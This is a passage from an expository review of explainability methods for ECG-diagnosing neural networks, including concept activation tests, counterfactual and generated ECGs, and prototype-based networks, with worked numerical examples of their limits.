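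The colours still do not show what determined a particular diagnosis, because the method stops before the network's final classification step. Boubekki and colleagues stress that a stretch's grouping does not necessarily make it important. Each colour also covers all 12 leads, so the method cannot mark a sign in aVL alone. However, it avoids dividing relevance arbitrarily between limb leads, because it uses only the network's activity on real ECGs, which the leftover weights from training do not affect.

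A clinical review of three misclassified recordings suggests that the colours might help doctors find extra heartbeats, though the study did not test this. In a recording labelled as a conduction disturbance, both classifiers predicted "normal", but the colours distinguished three extra beats that began in the ventricles.

### Testing for a clinical sign

A concept test checks whether a network responds to a sign that doctors already use. Wagner and colleagues used a version called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). For the sign "QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds", they collected ECGs with the sign and a random selection without it, and recorded the activity of one hidden layer for each ECG. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by this activity. The concept vector, $v$, is the direction in which the classifier separates them.

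Let $z$ be the layer's activity for one recording and $h(z)$ the diagnosis score that the later layers compute from it. The effect of moving the activity slightly towards the sign is

$$S = v \cdot \nabla h(z)$$

The TCAV score is the share of recordings for which $S$ is positive. A score near 1 means the sign consistently counts toward the diagnosis, and a score near 0 means it consistently counts against it.

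Wagner and colleagues repeated the test with ten concept vectors for each of ten trained networks. They accepted a result only if the linear classifier was more than 70 per cent accurate and the middle half of the 100 scores spanned less than 0.25 and did not include 0.5. In both network designs, a wide QRS complex counted as evidence for left bundle branch block, the voltage rule for left ventricular hypertrophy, and abnormal Q waves for an earlier heart attack. The wide complex and the Q waves also counted against a normal ECG. Many healthy people meet the voltage rule, which may explain why it did not consistently count against a normal ECG.

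The result for QRS width is especially useful because the researchers could not judge the role of width from their saliency maps. Concept tests can also cover relations between beats, such as an irregular rhythm, if someone can collect examples. Like the clusters, they are unaffected by the leftover limb-lead weights, because they use the gradient at a hidden layer.

But ECGs with a wide QRS complex differ from a random selection in other ways too. For example, their T waves often point in the opposite direction to the QRS complex. The concept vector may therefore represent a mixture of QRS width and the features that usually accompany it. A concept test also describes a network's behaviour across many patients, so it cannot explain why a particular patient received a diagnosis, and it can only find signs that someone thought to test. Wagner and colleagues did not try the method with clinicians.

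### Altering the ECG

Researchers can separate the effect of width from the effects of features that occur with it by changing one property of a recording and running the network again. The same approach can distinguish the effect of the QT interval's length from that of the T wave's height. Suppose a patient has a QT interval of 460 milliseconds and a T wave of 0.3 millivolts. Network A computes its risk score from the interval as (QT − 400)/100, and network B computes its score as twice the T wave's height. Both return 0.6, and the saliency map for either could highlight the T wave.

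| ECG | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| T wave 60 ms earlier, same height | 0 | 0.6 |
| T wave half as tall, same timing | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The separation is less clean in real networks. If network A located the end of the T wave where the voltage drops below 0.02 millivolts, and the wave fell to zero over 80 milliseconds, halving the wave's height would move that point about 5 milliseconds earlier. The score would fall by about 0.05, even though the wave still ended at the same time.

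Altered ECGs can also show whether a network needs two signs together. If it does, removing either sign eliminates the whole score rather than part of it.

Making such changes by hand requires guessing what matters, so several teams use software to search for counterfactual ECGs, altered versions that change the prediction. Tanyel, Atmaca and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable ECG analysis for myocardial infarction detection through counterfactuals*, altered ECG features to change the prediction from healthy to heart attack or the reverse, and two cardiologists checked the examples.

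*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* builds its altered ECGs from real ones. The method uses SHAP values to find important samples and turns them into rules about voltage ranges, which help to group the recordings of each diagnosis. The most central recording of each group becomes a prototype, 27 in all. For a new patient, the software picks the most similar prototype with the target diagnosis and stretches or compresses it so that its R peaks line up with the patient's. It then copies pieces of the prototype $x_p$ into the patient's recording $x_q$:

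$$x' = x_q \odot (1 - m) + x_p \odot m$$

Here $m$ is 1 for every sample to be copied and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means sample-by-sample multiplication. The software first copies the 10% of samples that differ most, counting differences near R peaks double, and then copies more until the prediction changes.

The aim is a small change that a doctor can understand at a glance, but the altered ECGs differed from the originals in 78 per cent of samples. That is about 9,400 of the 12,000 values in a recording with 12 leads and 1,000 time steps, far too many to show what the network relied on. The method reached the target diagnosis in 81.3 per cent of cases. The rate was 98.9 per cent for heart attacks but only 13.2 per cent for hypertrophy, for which 23 recordings were available as possible prototypes. Without R-peak alignment, the method always reached the target diagnosis, but the altered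 ECGs mixed heartbeats at different stages of the cycle.

Alignment also fixes the patient's rhythm, so these altered ECGs cannot show that a network used the spacing of the beats. They also do not preserve the identities between leads, because the software chooses the samples separately in each lead. Suppose leads I, II and III measure 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 millivolts in the patient and 0.3, 1.1 and 0.8 in the prototype. Lead III should equal II − I, but copying only lead II makes II − I equal 0.6 while lead III remains at 0.4. Copying all six limb leads together would preserve the identities, because both source recordings satisfy them.

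Three practitioners reviewed the results in interviews. They preferred seeing one altered ECG with highlighting to seeing several at once, and they objected when a simulated heart attack changed a combination of chest leads that did not match any known location of damage. The interviews did not measure whether the altered ECGs improved diagnosis. The professionals in the 2025 survey preferred a saliency map to a counterfactual display.

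### When the generator adds its own changes

Generative methods create new waveforms instead of copying old ones. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (2026) describes GCX, which produces "what-if" versions of a recording that raise or lower a network's output. The paper applies GCX to eight networks, six of which estimate known measurements, including the heights of the P, R and T waves and the PR interval. For these six, the altered ECGs can be checked against a known answer. If GCX raises the output of the PR network, for example, the PR interval in the altered ECG should lengthen. *CoFE* (Jang, Song and Jo, 2025), from the same group, presents altered ECGs for networks that detect atrial fibrillation and estimate blood potassium. These ECGs show how wave heights and intervals change with the prediction, which corresponds to level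 2.

Agreement between an altered ECG and medical knowledge is weaker evidence of how the network works than it seems, because the agreement may come from the generator. For example, a network might estimate potassium from the height of the T wave alone. High potassium can also lengthen the PR interval and widen the QRS complex, so a generator trained on patients' ECGs learns to associate these changes with a taller T wave. To raise the potassium estimate, it might make the T wave 0.3 millivolts taller, the PR interval 40 milliseconds longer and the QRS complex 20 milliseconds wider. A cardiologist would recognise the pattern and could easily conclude that the network uses all three changes.

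Applying the changes one at a time would expose the mistake. The taller T wave alone would raise the estimate by the full amount, and the other two changes would have no effect. Published altered ECGs would be much more convincing if they included this check.

A generator can also fail to show what the network used. For example, a generator trained only on clean recordings cannot add or remove the electrical hum of a particular machine. If the network relied on that hum, the altered ECG would show some other change that moves the prediction, and an auditor would not discover the fault.

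The identities between leads are easier to preserve. A generator satisfies them exactly if it produces only leads I, II and V1 to V6 and calculates the other four, whereas one that produces all 12 may satisfy them only approximately. The main evidence for GCX and *CoFE* is that the altered ECGs match known signs. That evidence does not show whether the altered ECGs help doctors make better decisions.

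### Networks built around examples

The methods so far explain a network after training. Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoECGNet*, instead built a network whose explanation is part of its calculation. During training, the network learns a set of prototypes, each tied to a real ECG or a segment of one. It classifies a new recording by how closely its internal features resemble those of each prototype:

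$$f_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\, s(z, p_k)$$

Here $s(z, p_k)$ is the similarity between the recording's features $z$ and prototype $p_k$, and $w_{ck}$ is the weight of that prototype for diagnosis $c$. If a recording has a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype for left bundle branch block and the weight is 3, that prototype adds 2.7 to the score. Separate branches of the network handle rhythm, the shape of particular waves, and abnormalities that extend across the recording.

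A prototype network shows the doctor the examples that produced its score, so nobody has to estimate afterwards how much each one contributed. But the network compares internal features, which the doctor cannot see. If it matches a patient's T wave to a prototype's, the match could depend on the QT interval or on the wave's height or shape. The prototypes satisfy the identities between leads because they come from real recordings.

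Sethi and colleagues tested the network on all 71 labels of PTB-XL and report accuracy competitive with leading ordinary networks. Clinicians who reviewed the prototypes rated them as representative and clear. These ratings support the choice of prototypes, but the clinicians did not use the prototypes to diagnose patients.

Other designs make the features readable. In *A Novel Variational Autoencoder Framework for Explainable AI-ECG*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues trained a model on more than 3 million ECGs to compress each recording into a short list of numbers and rebuild the recording from them. Changing one number and rebuilding the ECG shows which feature that number controls, so a doctor can inspect the reasons for a prediction made by a simple classifier that uses the list. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, from December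 2025, reports that building in interpretability reduces performance, so this approach may sacrifice some accuracy. *ProtoECGNet* may avoid much of that loss because its features can be as complex as an ordinary network's, but that complexity also makes them harder to read.
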